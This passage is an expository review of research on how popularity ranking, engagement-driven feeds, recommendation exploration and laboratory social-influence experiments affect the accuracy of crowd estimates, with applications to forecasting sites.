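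At these lower weights the crowd recovers from a bad start. Suppose correct items hold 23.6% of the points, as before, but λ is 0.6. Then 36% of the items in the feed are correct, 23% of visitors back them, and correct items gain 31% of the new points. Since 31% is more than 23.6%, their share of the points rises until the crowd reaches the informative state.

As λ rises, the climb from a low share gets slower. At the critical virality weight, 0.7825 in this case, there is for the first time a low share from which it stops. Crowds whose first few items happen to be wrong can now settle there. Dasaratha and He proved that the probability of settling there is already above zero at the critical weight itself, so expected accuracy drops abruptly. Their simulations, which start with eight items that are each correct with probability 55%, show the size of the drop:

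| Virality weight | Chance of the misleading state | Correct items' share of points if informative | Correct items' share of points if misleading | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.7825 | 0 | 86.2% | – | 86.2% |
| 0.80 | 30.6% | 86.5% | 23.6% | 67.3% |
| 0.84 | 32.9% | 87.1% | 19.5% | 64.9% |
| 0.92 | 30.3% | 86.5% | 22.5% | 67.1% |
| 1.00 | 26.8% | 86.7% | 25.6% | 70.3% |

The informative state does not get worse when λ passes the critical weight. The whole loss comes from crowds that end up in the other state, where the average visitor gives the right answer a probability of about 35% after reading the feed.

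Visitors know this can happen, so they trust the feed less. At λ = 0.80, a sample split five to three justifies only 58% confidence, down from 94%. From about λ = 0.86 upward, some visitors follow their own evidence against a five-to-three majority, so expected accuracy recovers a little toward the bottom of the table but never returns to 86%. Longer feeds are more fragile, since the critical weight is 0.88 for six items and 0.72 for ten.

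The model applies to the comments, articles or individual forecasts that a site displays under a single question. It does not apply to how a site chooses which questions to show, because items about different questions don't bear on the same answer. The model rewards people for being right, which is closer to a forecasting site's scoring than to anything on social media, and this makes the result more worrying. People in the model already do their best to be accurate, so scoring people for accuracy does not rule out the misleading state.

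The main difference between the model and a forecasting site is that in the model nobody ever learns the answer and no public news arrives. On a forecasting site, news may move the crowd out of a misleading state, and the question's resolution will expose it, but by then the site has published a wrong aggregate for weeks or months. Forecasting sites also usually display the aggregate, which the model leaves out. An operator can check for the misleading state before the resolution by comparing the answer favored by the popular items with the answer favored by the whole pool, with every item counted equally. In the model, if the pool is large and the two answers differ, the crowd is almost certainly in the misleading state.

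### Random first, popular later

Dasaratha and He propose that the platform start with λ = 0 and switch to λ = 1 after a set number of visitors. While the display is random, independent evidence accumulates and the correct side almost surely takes the lead. Showing only popular items after that amplifies the lead. In the example, correct items end up with about 88% of the points, which is the most that any fixed weight can achieve even in its good state. If the platform used λ = 1 from the start, the expected share would be 70%.

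The platform doesn't need to know the right answer to do this, and it treats both sides alike. But the theorem concerns very large crowds and gives no formula for when to switch. A typical Metaculus question draws about 200 forecasts, so it might be in the random phase for most of the time it is open. The model also doesn't allow for news that changes the right forecast, after which the site would probably need a new random phase. A curator tuned for engagement would have little reason to run one if visitors prefer popular items.

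### What an engagement-seeking platform would choose

Dasaratha and He treat the virality weight as given. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) ask which ranking a platform would choose.

In this model, people want to know some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person has a private estimate, drawn from a bell curve around the truth, and each news item contains an estimate drawn in the same way. The platform shows the items in a ranked list. Before clicking, a user can tell only whether an item's estimate is on the same side of a benchmark as her own, and most users prefer items that are. Moving an item up one place also multiplies its chance of a click by a factor between 1 and 2.

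After reading the item she clicked, the user may like or share it, which Germano and colleagues call highlighting. She highlights an item only if its estimate is close to hers, and users with extreme estimates are more likely to be users who highlight at all. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for the click and a further η for a highlight, then re-ranks the list for the next user. So extreme users push extreme items up the list, moderate users click on those items because they are near the top, and the clicks keep them there.

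Over many rounds, the clicks on an item reporting estimate y are roughly proportional to

1 + η × μ(y),

where μ(y) measures how many highlights the item would attract if there were no ranking. With the simplest version of their highlighting formula, an item 1.5 standard deviations from the truth attracts about 5.5 times as many highlights as an item exactly at the truth. If highlights don't count (η = 0), the two items get equal traffic. With η = 20 the extreme item gets about twice as many clicks, and with η = 100 about 3.7 times as many. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. The formula rests on an assumption that an item's average rank improves in a straight line with its expected popularity, which Germano and colleagues support with simulations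 but do not prove.

They define engagement as clicks plus highlights, and they weigh it against harm in a single objective:

W = ψ × engagement − (1 − ψ) × misinformation × polarization.

Misinformation is the average distance from the truth, polarization is the gap between the sides, and ψ is the importance of engagement. A higher η always raises engagement, misinformation and polarization, so choosing η involves a trade-off. The best η is as large as possible if only engagement matters and zero if only the harms matter.

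Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on each highlight and expect the platform's preferred η to fall as the tax rises. But in their model every user clicks exactly one item, so total clicks are fixed and the platform's payoff is a constant plus (1 − tax) × highlights. A tax below 1 would then leave the platform's choice unchanged, and a tax above 1 would reduce η to zero. For η to fall gradually, the model would need an added feature, such as users who visit less when the ranking is dull.

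The harm also depends on who highlights items. If moderate and extreme users are equally likely to highlight, a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarization, because most users' estimates, and the items they like, are close to the truth. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which people with extreme views do much of the sharing of political news, but not of sport or entertainment news. If forecasters behave similarly, engagement ranking could distort what election forecasters read, but be harmless or even helpful for people forecasting who will win a quiz show.

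Even in the harmful case, the crowd's average may stay accurate. The model is symmetric, so over many runs the extreme items on the two sides balance and the average of what people read stays at the truth, even though individuals become less accurate. In any one run, however, a few items dominate the top of the list, and they may not balance. Ranking each side's list mainly by its own side's clicks, a simple form of personalization, raises engagement and polarization further but hardly affects misinformation.

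Users in this model follow fixed habits, and nobody rewards them for accuracy or tells them the truth. On a forecasting site, scoring penalizes forecasts that are too extreme. Someone who says 95% when the right forecast is 60% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.12. But clicks, likes and comments aren't scored even there, so the same loop could run in the discussion under a question. Each resolution shows who was right, though, so the site can give those people's likes more weight, which a news feed mostly can't do.

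### Steering people toward neglected options

Popularity ranking also affects which questions get forecasts at all. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) models how popularity reinforces itself. When the quality of items has little influence, the system spends nearly all its time locked into "monopoly states". The time it stays locked in scales roughly as 1/(γ + e), where γ is the influence of quality and e is the platform's exploration rate (how often it promotes items regardless of popularity). A small amount of exploration therefore shortens that time greatly when γ is close to zero.

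Exploration requires someone to try an unpopular item and risk a worse result. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies how a platform can get people to take that risk. People arrive one at a time and choose between two options whose payoffs are fixed but unknown. Only the platform sees what earlier people received. In the paper's example, option A's payoff is between −1 and 5 and option B's is between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The first person picks A because its average payoff is 2, compared with 0 for B.

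If the platform publishes A's reward, the second person tries B only if that reward was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone keeps choosing A. Overall, there is a 21% chance that B is better and nobody ever finds out.

Suppose instead that the platform keeps A's payoff secret and recommends B to the second person whenever A paid 1 or less. She can work out that A paid 0 on average in those cases, the same as she expects from B, so she is willing to follow the recommendation. The chance that someone tests B doubles to one in three. A third person who gets a recommendation for B can't tell whether the platform has already found B to be better or is using her to test it. The platform can therefore have her test B in some cases where A paid more than 1. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of people who have to take such a risk stays below a fixed limit, however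 large the crowd is, so the average loss per person shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows.

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) models a platform that decides whether to recommend a new product and can encourage exploration only as long as its recommendations stay credible. Suppose that a film has a 40% chance of being good, that people will watch it only if the chance is at least 50%, and that the platform's own research identifies a good film one time in four. If the platform recommended every film to everyone, a recommendation would carry no information and nobody would watch. Che and Hörner's formula allows the platform to recommend an unproven film, one its research has not identified as good, to a third of visitors. People who get a recommendation then put the chance that the film is good at exactly 50%.

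Che and Hörner call these unearned recommendations "spam". They find that a platform serving its users should send very little spam just after a release, when hardly anyone could have tested the product, and more as its recommendations become credible. The platform should stop if no good news arrives. Its own research and a base of fans who would watch anyway speed this up, because they give people a reason to believe an early recommendation.

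A new forecast question has a similar problem. Nobody has answered it, so nobody knows whether it is interesting, and a popularity ranking will never show it. Che and Hörner's advice to start small would suit a curator that wants to test such questions without losing its users' trust. The models' other advice fits forecasting poorly, because in both the platform eventually sends everyone to the best option. A forecasting site should keep spreading people across questions, since the thousandth forecast on a popular question adds almost nothing to its accuracy.

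Secrecy is also harder to maintain in forecasting. Kremer and colleagues' platform relies on people not knowing what earlier people found, but forecasters can usually browse all the questions and see the price or the average forecast. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) describes a later extension in which people also see the recommendations their friends received.

One could instead treat the forecasters as the options, with the site trying to learn which newcomers are good. Scoring removes most of the conflict, because the site can record a newcomer's forecasts without showing them to anyone and check them when the questions resolve. A film site can't do this, because someone has to watch a film before the site can learn whether it is good.

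In both models, the platform also tries to do what is best for its users. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor, which earns money from advertising. They reason that it attracts the most visitors when it serves the average visitor best. In the model by Germano and colleagues, the ranking that produces the most engagement leaves users furthest from the truth. These views conflict only if people return to a site for reasons other than the quality of what they learned there, which seems likely on a site where people bet for fun.

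Users can also influence what a platform shows other people. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model a recommender that estimates people's tastes from incomplete ratings and therefore misses the tastes of a minority. If enough mainstream users deliberately interact with a niche item, the recommender learns the minority's taste and serves that group better without serving others worse. The platform's total engagement also rises, even when the users intend a protest. In the paper's survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with content or avoided it to influence what others saw. Similarly, if enough forecasters answered a neglected question, the curator could start showing it to the few people who know the subject.

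### Steering a group by choosing its posts

A platform can also move a group toward its own target by choosing what people see. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models a platform that can only decide who sees each post and cannot write or alter posts.

Users lean left or right, and their posts usually match their leaning. Each user then chooses an action, such as how actively to take part in a campaign. She wants her action to fit her own leaning, the overall balance of everyone's posts, and what others do. The platform knows each user's leaning but not what they will post. Users don't know how the platform selects posts, and they don't try to work it out from their feeds.

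To push the group as far right as possible, the platform shows everyone only the posts of right-leaning users. Suppose 100 users, half leaning each way, each write one post, and 70% of posts match their author's leaning. Each reader sees 50 posts, about 35 favoring the right and 15 the left. Knowing nothing about the 50 hidden posts, she assumes they split 25 to 25 and concludes that the total is 60 to 40, when it is actually about 50 to 50.

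Chitiva and Hernández proved that the group's total action depends on how many people see each post, not on who they are, because all readers of a post give it the same weight. That weight grows with the size of the audience, since a widely seen post also helps readers predict what others will do. If there are 101 users who care equally about matching others and about their own ideal, a post that nobody else sees gets half of its full weight in its author's own decision, a post that 50 others see gets two thirds, and a post that everyone sees gets its full weight. A regulator could therefore change who sees each post while keeping each audience the same size, for instance to reduce the differences between users' actions, without changing the total that the platform cares about. Hiding a small minority's posts can raise users' total welfare above what it would be if everyone saw everything,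 because users lose less by failing to match one another.

A forecaster's score depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't reward matching others. Setting the wish to match others to zero in the model removes the extra weight on widely seen posts, but the error of 60 to 40 remains. Readers make this error because they treat a selected sample as a fair one, and even if they are rewarded for accuracy, they don't learn how the platform selected the posts. If they knew the selection rule, they would infer that the hidden posts came from the left and split about 15 to 35, and they would reach the correct total. Users in the virality model know the rule and allow for it, and they can be misled only above the critical weight.

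In Chitiva and Hernández's model, people try to estimate the sum of their own posts. Forecast questions, however, have answers outside the site, so a persistent bias can be detected. If a curator kept showing people the arguments for yes, the site's aggregate forecasts would run too high, and this would show up when they were compared with the outcomes of a few hundred questions. This check would miss a bias on one important question, because a single outcome can't show whether the right forecast was 50% or 60%.

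## Laboratory experiments on seeing other people's estimates

In the models, seeing other people's answers can make a crowd more or less accurate, depending on who sees what and when. Laboratory experiments can test this because the researchers know the right answers and control what each participant sees. In most of them, participants estimate a number, such as the calories in a meal, and the researchers measure how far the group's average is from the truth.

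### The Zurich experiment

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and divided them into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle. Each student answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered there in 2006 and the length of its border with Italy, and answered each question five times. On two questions they saw no one else's answers between rounds, on two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, answers within 20% or 40% earned less, and agreeing with others earned nothing. The students learned the right answer only after the fifth round.

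A few people guessed enormous numbers, so the mean of the first guesses for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometer, when the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives outliers less weight, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the guesses. They measured the group's error as the squared distance between the average logarithm and the logarithm of the truth, and its diversity as the variance of the logarithms.

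Researchers claimed three effects, including a "social influence effect": when students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Without social information, neither the spread of answers nor the group's error changed much.

The "range reduction effect" concerns where the truth lies among the answers. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's 12 answers and gave the group 6 points if the truth lay between the two middle answers, 5 if it lay only within the range of the middle four, and so on down to 0 if it lay outside the range of all 12. Groups with social information scored about one point lower than those without it.

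The "confidence effect" was that confidence rose more among students who saw other people's answers than among those who didn't, even though the groups were no more accurate. Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers.

Despite the paper's title, the error of the groups' averages fell slightly under social influence. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to showing the students the ordinary mean, which was usually far too high. The geometric mean was a little too low, so when students moved their estimates toward the number they saw, the geometric mean happened to move closer to the truth.

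Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalyzed the data and pointed out that individual students had become more accurate and earned more. The gain in accuracy follows from the diversity prediction theorem, since individual error must fall if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. Farrell suggested that the students' extra confidence was associated with their higher rewards.

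In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) agreed on behalf of the original team that individual gains were to be expected, but noted that the students stated their confidence before they learned what they had earned. The team worried mainly about outsiders. A decision maker who sees a range of opinions from confident experts will assume that the truth lies somewhere in the middle, which may be a poor guess if the experts have already influenced one another.

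When people's answers converge, their mean can look more precise without being more accurate. Suppose 12 answers have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.5 away from the truth. An analyst who treats the answers as independent computes a standard error of 1/√12 = 0.29, so the truth is 1.7 standard errors away, which is not unusual. If the answers then converge to a standard deviation of 0.4 around the same mean, the computed standard error falls to 0.12 and the truth is 4.3 standard errors away.

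Farrell and Rauhut are both right, because they are concerned with different people. Seeing other people's estimates helps those who answer the question and does not harm those who read only the group's average. It harms those who treat the spread of the estimates as a measure of uncertainty. A forecasting site that draws a band around its median to show how much forecasters disagree would encourage readers to make that mistake.

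### Who sees whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the way people are connected affects the accuracy of their group's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. In 13 groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. Another 13 groups were star networks, in which one randomly chosen person saw the average of the other 39, and those 39 saw only that person's answer. In eight control groups, people saw no one else's answers. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so participants couldn't tell which kind they were in.

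Everyone answered alone first and then revised twice. Some questions asked for a count or a price, such as the number of candies in a jar, and others asked for a percentage, such as the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the first answers:

| Group | Error of the group's mean, first answer | Error of the group's mean, third answer |
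|---|---|---|
| Even network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No social information | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star network, center on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star network, center on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the even networks, the mean estimate became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. The average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, but only from 1.00 to 0.97 in the control groups, so little of the improvement came from people reconsidering their answers on their own.

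In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the mean estimate improved because people who were further from the truth revised more. This was true even when Becker and colleagues compared people who were equally far from the figure they were shown. The correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.25. Accurate people revised less, so they had more influence on the final mean. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward the others, the mean would hardly have changed.

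This gain of about a tenth is modest, and a similar one may have gone undetected in the Zurich experiment. Becker (2018) argues in his dissertation that the Zurich sample was too small to detect the improvement his model predicts for it.

### Why a central person's error spreads

In the star network, everything depended on one person. People whose revisions landed between their own answer and the one on the screen kept a weight of 0.63 on their own answer, on average, in the first revision. The other 0.37 went to what they saw. In a star, that means 39 people all give 0.37 to the same person. After one revision the center has a weight of

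(39 × 0.37 + 0.63) / 40 = 0.38

in the group's mean, and each of the others has about 0.016. The squares of these weights add up to 0.15, so if the first answers were independent and equally good, the group of 40 would now be about as accurate as seven people answering alone.

An inaccurate center can still help the group. Suppose the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80. A center who says 130 is further from the truth than the group's mean, but still pulls the mean up to about 98. A center who says 60 pulls it down to about 73. In the experiment, the center was on the helpful side on 30 questions and on the harmful side on 27, so a random center was about as likely to help as to harm.

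The researchers also could not have done much better by choosing centers with a good record, because the correlation between a person's errors on different types of question was only 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages. Forecasting may be different, since the Polymarket research suggests that a small minority of traders supplies most of the accuracy. A site that can identify such people could gain by making them central, as long as they are more accurate than the crowd's combined estimate and not just its average member.

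The centers themselves became more accurate, with their average error falling from 0.98 to 0.78. They were the only people in the group who saw the average of 39 answers.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give a general formula for how far a group's mean moves when people repeatedly average their own view with other people's:

change in the mean / standard deviation of first answers = c × r.

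Here c is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its average, so it measures how unequal their influence is, and r is the correlation between a person's influence and their first answer. If everyone has equal influence, c is 0 and the mean can't move. In the star above, c is about 2.3. If the center's first answer is one standard deviation above the mean, r is 0.16 and the mean rises by about 0.36 standard deviations.

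Whether that movement helps depends on who has the influence. Pilgrim and Becker show that the mean moves toward the truth when influence correlates more strongly with accuracy than with closeness to the average. When the average is wrong, people close to it are wrong too, and a group that listens mostly to them moves further from the truth. The group can also overshoot if influence follows accuracy too closely, because the most accurate person is often less accurate than the group's mean. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't check this part of the theory directly because they couldn't tell from the existing experiments how much influence each person had.

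When a forecasting site's curator puts the same popular comment or well-known forecaster at the top of everyone's page, it creates something close to a star network. The network is more even if the curator shows each person a different handful of forecasts. Ranking by engagement tends to produce a star network unless the operator prevents it.

### Individuals gain more often than groups

Pilgrim and Becker also reanalyzed six earlier experiments, including the two above, which covered 2,236 cases of one group answering one question. Answers moved closer together in 90% of the cases and further apart in 9%. When they moved closer together, the average individual improved more than the group did, as the theorem requires. The difference between the two improvements was about 0.64 of the initial variance of the answers.

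Individuals can therefore improve while the group gets worse, and they often did. Even in groups whose mean got worse, people who revised their estimates after a discussion, or after seeing numbers in an even network, were more likely to move closer to the truth than further from it. In star networks whose mean got worse, however, people who revised did no better than chance.

It might seem that experts should avoid looking at the crowd. If an expert's error is independent of the crowd's, the best weight for the expert to put on their own view is

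variance of the crowd's error / (variance of the expert's error + variance of the crowd's error).

An expert whose error variance is a quarter of the crowd's should still give the crowd a weight of 20%. Pilgrim and Becker ranked participants by their accuracy on other questions and found that even the top quarter usually gained from seeing the group's estimates. They warn that the top quarter is a broad category, so the gain may not extend to people with real expertise.

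These results don't settle what a forecasting site should do, because the site publishes the aggregate. If each user's forecast improves a lot but the median gets slightly worse, users may well be happier and the site's readers slightly worse off.

### Answering in sequence

Participants in these experiments answered privately before seeing anyone else's answer, a step that experiments on cascades leave out. In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced the cascade model with urns and colored balls in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew one ball from it and put it back. The ball's color pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Participants announced in turn which urn they thought it was, earning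 money for a right answer. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier announcements should have led someone to ignore their own draw, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

People in such experiments still copy others less than they should. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 of them and used participants' actual choices to work out when a person would have earned more by following others against their own evidence. In those situations, participants earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than if they had chosen at random. On average, they went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were at least two to one.

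The same habit appears when people estimate numbers. Someone who sees the average of four equally good, independent answers should put a weight of only 0.2 on their own, or 0.5 if they see just one other answer. The participants in the network experiment put 0.63 on their own. This extra weight makes each person's estimate somewhat less accurate, but it also keeps their evidence in the aggregate, where later people can use it.

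In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) had people choose between two answers one after another. Some saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others saw nothing. When people saw the counts, each person's answer was more likely to be right, but majorities were wrong more often. In the cascade model, too, watching others makes each person slightly more likely to be right but makes the majority far less reliable.

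Frey and van de Rijt also ran an online experiment with longer sequences. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions showed no sign of reversing.

The harm depends on how strongly people follow. Suppose person k has a private estimate x and sees M, the average of the k − 1 answers so far. They report (1 − w)x + wM, where w is the pull of the display. The running average then becomes

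M × (k − 1 + w)/k + (1 − w)x/k.

The first person's answer thus keeps a share of (k − 1 + w)/k each time someone new arrives, which is more than the (k − 1)/k that it would keep if nobody looked. With 100 people and independent private errors, the result is:

| Pull of the display, w | First person's weight in the final average | Independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
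| 0.3 | 4% | 82 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 42 |
| 0.8 | 43% | 5 |

If the same 100 people had first answered privately, seen the average, and then moved toward it, their final average would equal their original one at any value of w, and the crowd would still be worth 100 independent estimates. At the pull of 0.37 found in the network experiment, the loss from skipping the private answer would be fairly small. The loss becomes severe only when most people mostly copy, which is most likely on questions they know little about. That fits the results on the hard questions in Frey and van de Rijt's longer sequences.

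### A thousand questions

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest test of sequential answering in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people on 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, from the populations of countries to the breeds of dogs. They randomly assigned people to four conditions. A control group saw no one else's answers. A second group saw the three most recent answers, a third saw three answers from the most confident people, and a fourth saw the consensus, meaning the median so far or, for multiple-choice questions, the three most popular options in order. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each condition. People in the last three groups did not give a private answer before seeing other people's, although the first three people on each question had no earlier answers to see.

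Simoiu and colleagues treated the crowd as one more participant and ranked its answer among those of the control group. A rank of 66 means the crowd beat about 66% of individuals.

| What people saw | Crowd's rank, numerical questions | Crowd's average relative error, numerical questions | Crowd's rank, multiple choice | Crowd correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
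| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

Seeing a few individual answers did not significantly change the crowd's rank, but seeing the consensus lowered it. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd that saw the consensus got five more questions in every hundred wrong than the control crowd. On numerical questions, it ranked lower than the control crowd but had a smaller average relative error. A few huge errors can dominate that average, while a ranking counts every question equally, so the consensus display may have prevented some very bad answers and made many ordinary ones slightly worse.

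Simoiu and colleagues separated the questions by whether the first three answers happened to be good or poor, and the harm came from the questions with a poor start. On those questions, the crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but the crowds that saw the consensus did not. Participants in the consensus condition could see how many answers it was based on, so they had a reason to ignore a consensus of three people, but they still gave it too much weight.

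One likely reason for the difference is how long early answers stay in each display. A display of the three most recent answers shows each one only to the next three people, so its influence fades. A running median still includes the first answers after a hundred people have arrived. The form of the display matters too. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2021) reports that people follow an average more than a list of the individual estimates behind it. In the Zurich experiment, the truth's position among the answers also moved further toward the edge when students saw the average than when they saw all 12 answers.

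Forecasting sites usually show this kind of running consensus. Banerjee's remedy is to keep the first people to arrive from seeing one another's choices, which would remove the bad starts with little downside.

### The same pull, two results

Suppose one group of five people estimates how many days a strike will last, and another group of five does the same for a different strike. Both groups happen to give the same estimates of 50, 60, 80, 110 and 200, so the mean is 100 and the median is 80. The site shows everyone the mean, and everyone moves their estimate halfway toward it. The first strike lasts 100 days and the second lasts 70.

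| | Private estimates | After moving halfway to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 50, 60, 80, 110, 200 | 75, 80, 90, 105, 150 |
| Median | 80 | 90 |
| Median's error, strike of 100 days | 20 | 10 |
| Average individual error, strike of 100 days | 44 | 22 |
| Median's error, strike of 70 days | 10 | 20 |
| Average individual error, strike of 70 days | 42 | 30 |

Individuals in both groups improve, but the same influence halves the median's error for the first group and doubles it for the second. An experimenter who had studied only one kind of question would have confidently concluded that influence makes the median more accurate or that it makes it less accurate, depending on the kind.

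Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, built a model of the Zurich experiment that works in this way. Each person drifts toward the displayed mean with strength α and back toward their own first answer with strength β. Apart from small random changes, they settle at

(α × mean + β × own first answer) / (α + β).

When estimates are pulled toward the ordinary mean, that mean does not change, but the geometric mean rises toward it because the answers are skewed. With the skew in Mavrodiev and colleagues' simulations, the geometric mean can rise by up to 43%. A strong pull helps if the truth is far above the crowd's starting point. If the truth is about 11% above, a mild pull helps, but a strong one carries the crowd past the truth. If the truth is below the starting point, any pull hurts. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that whether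 social influence is good or bad for crowds is an "ill-defined" question unless one knows where the crowd starts.

Probability forecasts are capped at 100%, but they are often skewed for unlikely events. Suppose five people put an event at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 39%. The median is 3% and the mean is 10%. If a site displays the mean and everyone moves halfway toward it, the median more than doubles, to 6.5%. If the site displays the median instead, it stays at 3% however far people move toward it, because no one moves past it. A site that publishes a median should therefore not show people the mean.

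### When a few loud voices help

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that even concentrated influence can be better than equal influence if the first estimates have a long tail. In their model, the group's estimate is

ω × (one random person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of all estimates),

where ω is 0 if everyone counts equally and 1 if one person decides. They ask how often the group comes closer to the truth with ω above 0 than with ω = 0.

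Suppose ten people guess a quantity whose true value is 100. Nine guess 100 and one guesses 2,000, so the mean is 290. If the group's estimate instead puts two thirds of the weight on this mean and one third on the guess of a randomly chosen person, it drops to 227 whenever that person guessed 100. In this example, concentrating influence on one random person therefore makes the group's estimate more accurate 90% of the time.

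In the remaining case the outlier gets the extra weight, and the estimate jumps to 860. The average squared error is 72,200 with the extra weight and 36,100 without it. In general, giving a random person extra weight ω adds ω² times the variance of the estimates to the expected squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues note that the result depends on how one measures error. Under the Brier score, which is a squared error, concentrating weight at random always increases the error on average. A site would do better to use a median to limit the effect of outliers.

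They then reanalyzed four experiments, including the Zurich and network experiments, with 2,885 people and 54 tasks. For each task they computed a number R between 0 and 1 that measures how much better a long-tailed curve (the log-normal) fits the first estimates than a bell curve does. Social interaction tended to improve the group's estimates when R was above 0.5 and to worsen them when R was below 0.5. The first estimates had long tails in most tasks.

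This is good evidence that the shape of the distribution of first estimates matters. It is weaker evidence about the concentration of influence, because Almaatouq and colleagues had no measure of each person's influence and assumed that any social interaction makes influence less equal. Their regression therefore compares groups that saw other people's answers with groups that didn't. When the estimates have a long tail, the simplest explanation for the improvement is that people with extreme estimates see they are far from everyone else and revise toward the group.

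### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the designs are side by side:

| Experiment | Private answer first? | What people saw | Effect on the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | The mean, or all 12 answers | No significant change |
| Becker and colleagues, even network | Yes | The mean of four people | Better |
| Becker and colleagues, star network | Yes | One person's answer | Better or worse, depending on that person |
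| Frey and van de Rijt | No | A running count | Worse |
| Simoiu and colleagues, consensus | No | A running median or the most popular options | Mostly worse |
| Simoiu and colleagues, individual answers | No | Three recent or confident answers | No significant change |

Having people answer privately before they see other estimates seems to matter most. They then start from their own evidence, and the display can include everyone's evidence at once. Without that step, the display reflects whatever the first people to answer thought. The harm was clearest when people gave no private answer and saw a running summary of all the earlier answers.

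Making a few people's estimates much more visible than everyone else's adds a separate risk, which collecting private answers first doesn't remove. Participants in the star networks gave private answers first, and the groups still went wrong when the central person's estimate was on the wrong side. But a site that stores the private answers can always average those instead.

The effect of seeing other people's estimates depends largely on how the initial errors are distributed. When the errors have long tails, people can improve by seeing that their estimates are far from everyone else's. Seeing other estimates doesn't offer this correction when everyone shares a bias, and it can hide the bias. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) write in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that a biased crowd bunches more tightly around its wrong answer after people see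 one another's estimates, which gives an impression of agreement.

Becker's dissertation distinguishes informational influence, in which people follow others because they treat their answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they follow others to fit in. It cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed much less when they were anonymous. The number-guessing experiments kept people anonymous and paid them for accuracy, so they mostly measure informational influence. A site with real names, followers and likes adds normative influence, so the laboratory results probably understate how much people there would conform.

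### From trivia to forecasts

Participants in these experiments had to answer whatever question they were given. This makes the results cleaner, but the experiments provide evidence only about the effects of showing people others' forecasts, not about what happens when a curator decides who answers which question.

Forecasting over months differs from guessing the number of candies in a jar because the right answer can change between rounds. Suppose a crowd's average is 40% and this morning's news should raise it to 70%. A user who has read the news but moves 30% of the way toward the displayed average enters 61%, so showing her the average makes the site slower to react. On another day, the average may already reflect news she has missed, and she would do best to move toward it. Experiments with fixed facts can't measure how often each of these happens.

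Participants also had little or no chance to gather new information. In the network experiment they had one minute per answer, and the Zurich rules banned internet use. Such experiments measure how well people combine what they already know. Much of a forecasting site's value comes from people who spend an evening reading, and they have less reason to do so when the site shows an average of 90%. Showing the average could therefore look harmless in the laboratory and still reduce the evidence that reaches the site.

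Crowds can also improve over time, because forecasters who answer hundreds of questions learn how accurate they are, and so do the site's operators. Participants in the laboratory experiments had to guess whether a stranger's estimate was worth following, usually from the estimate alone. Someone with three years of Brier scores has a better idea of when to keep their own estimate. If they keep it when they are right, the effect that improved the even networks should be stronger.

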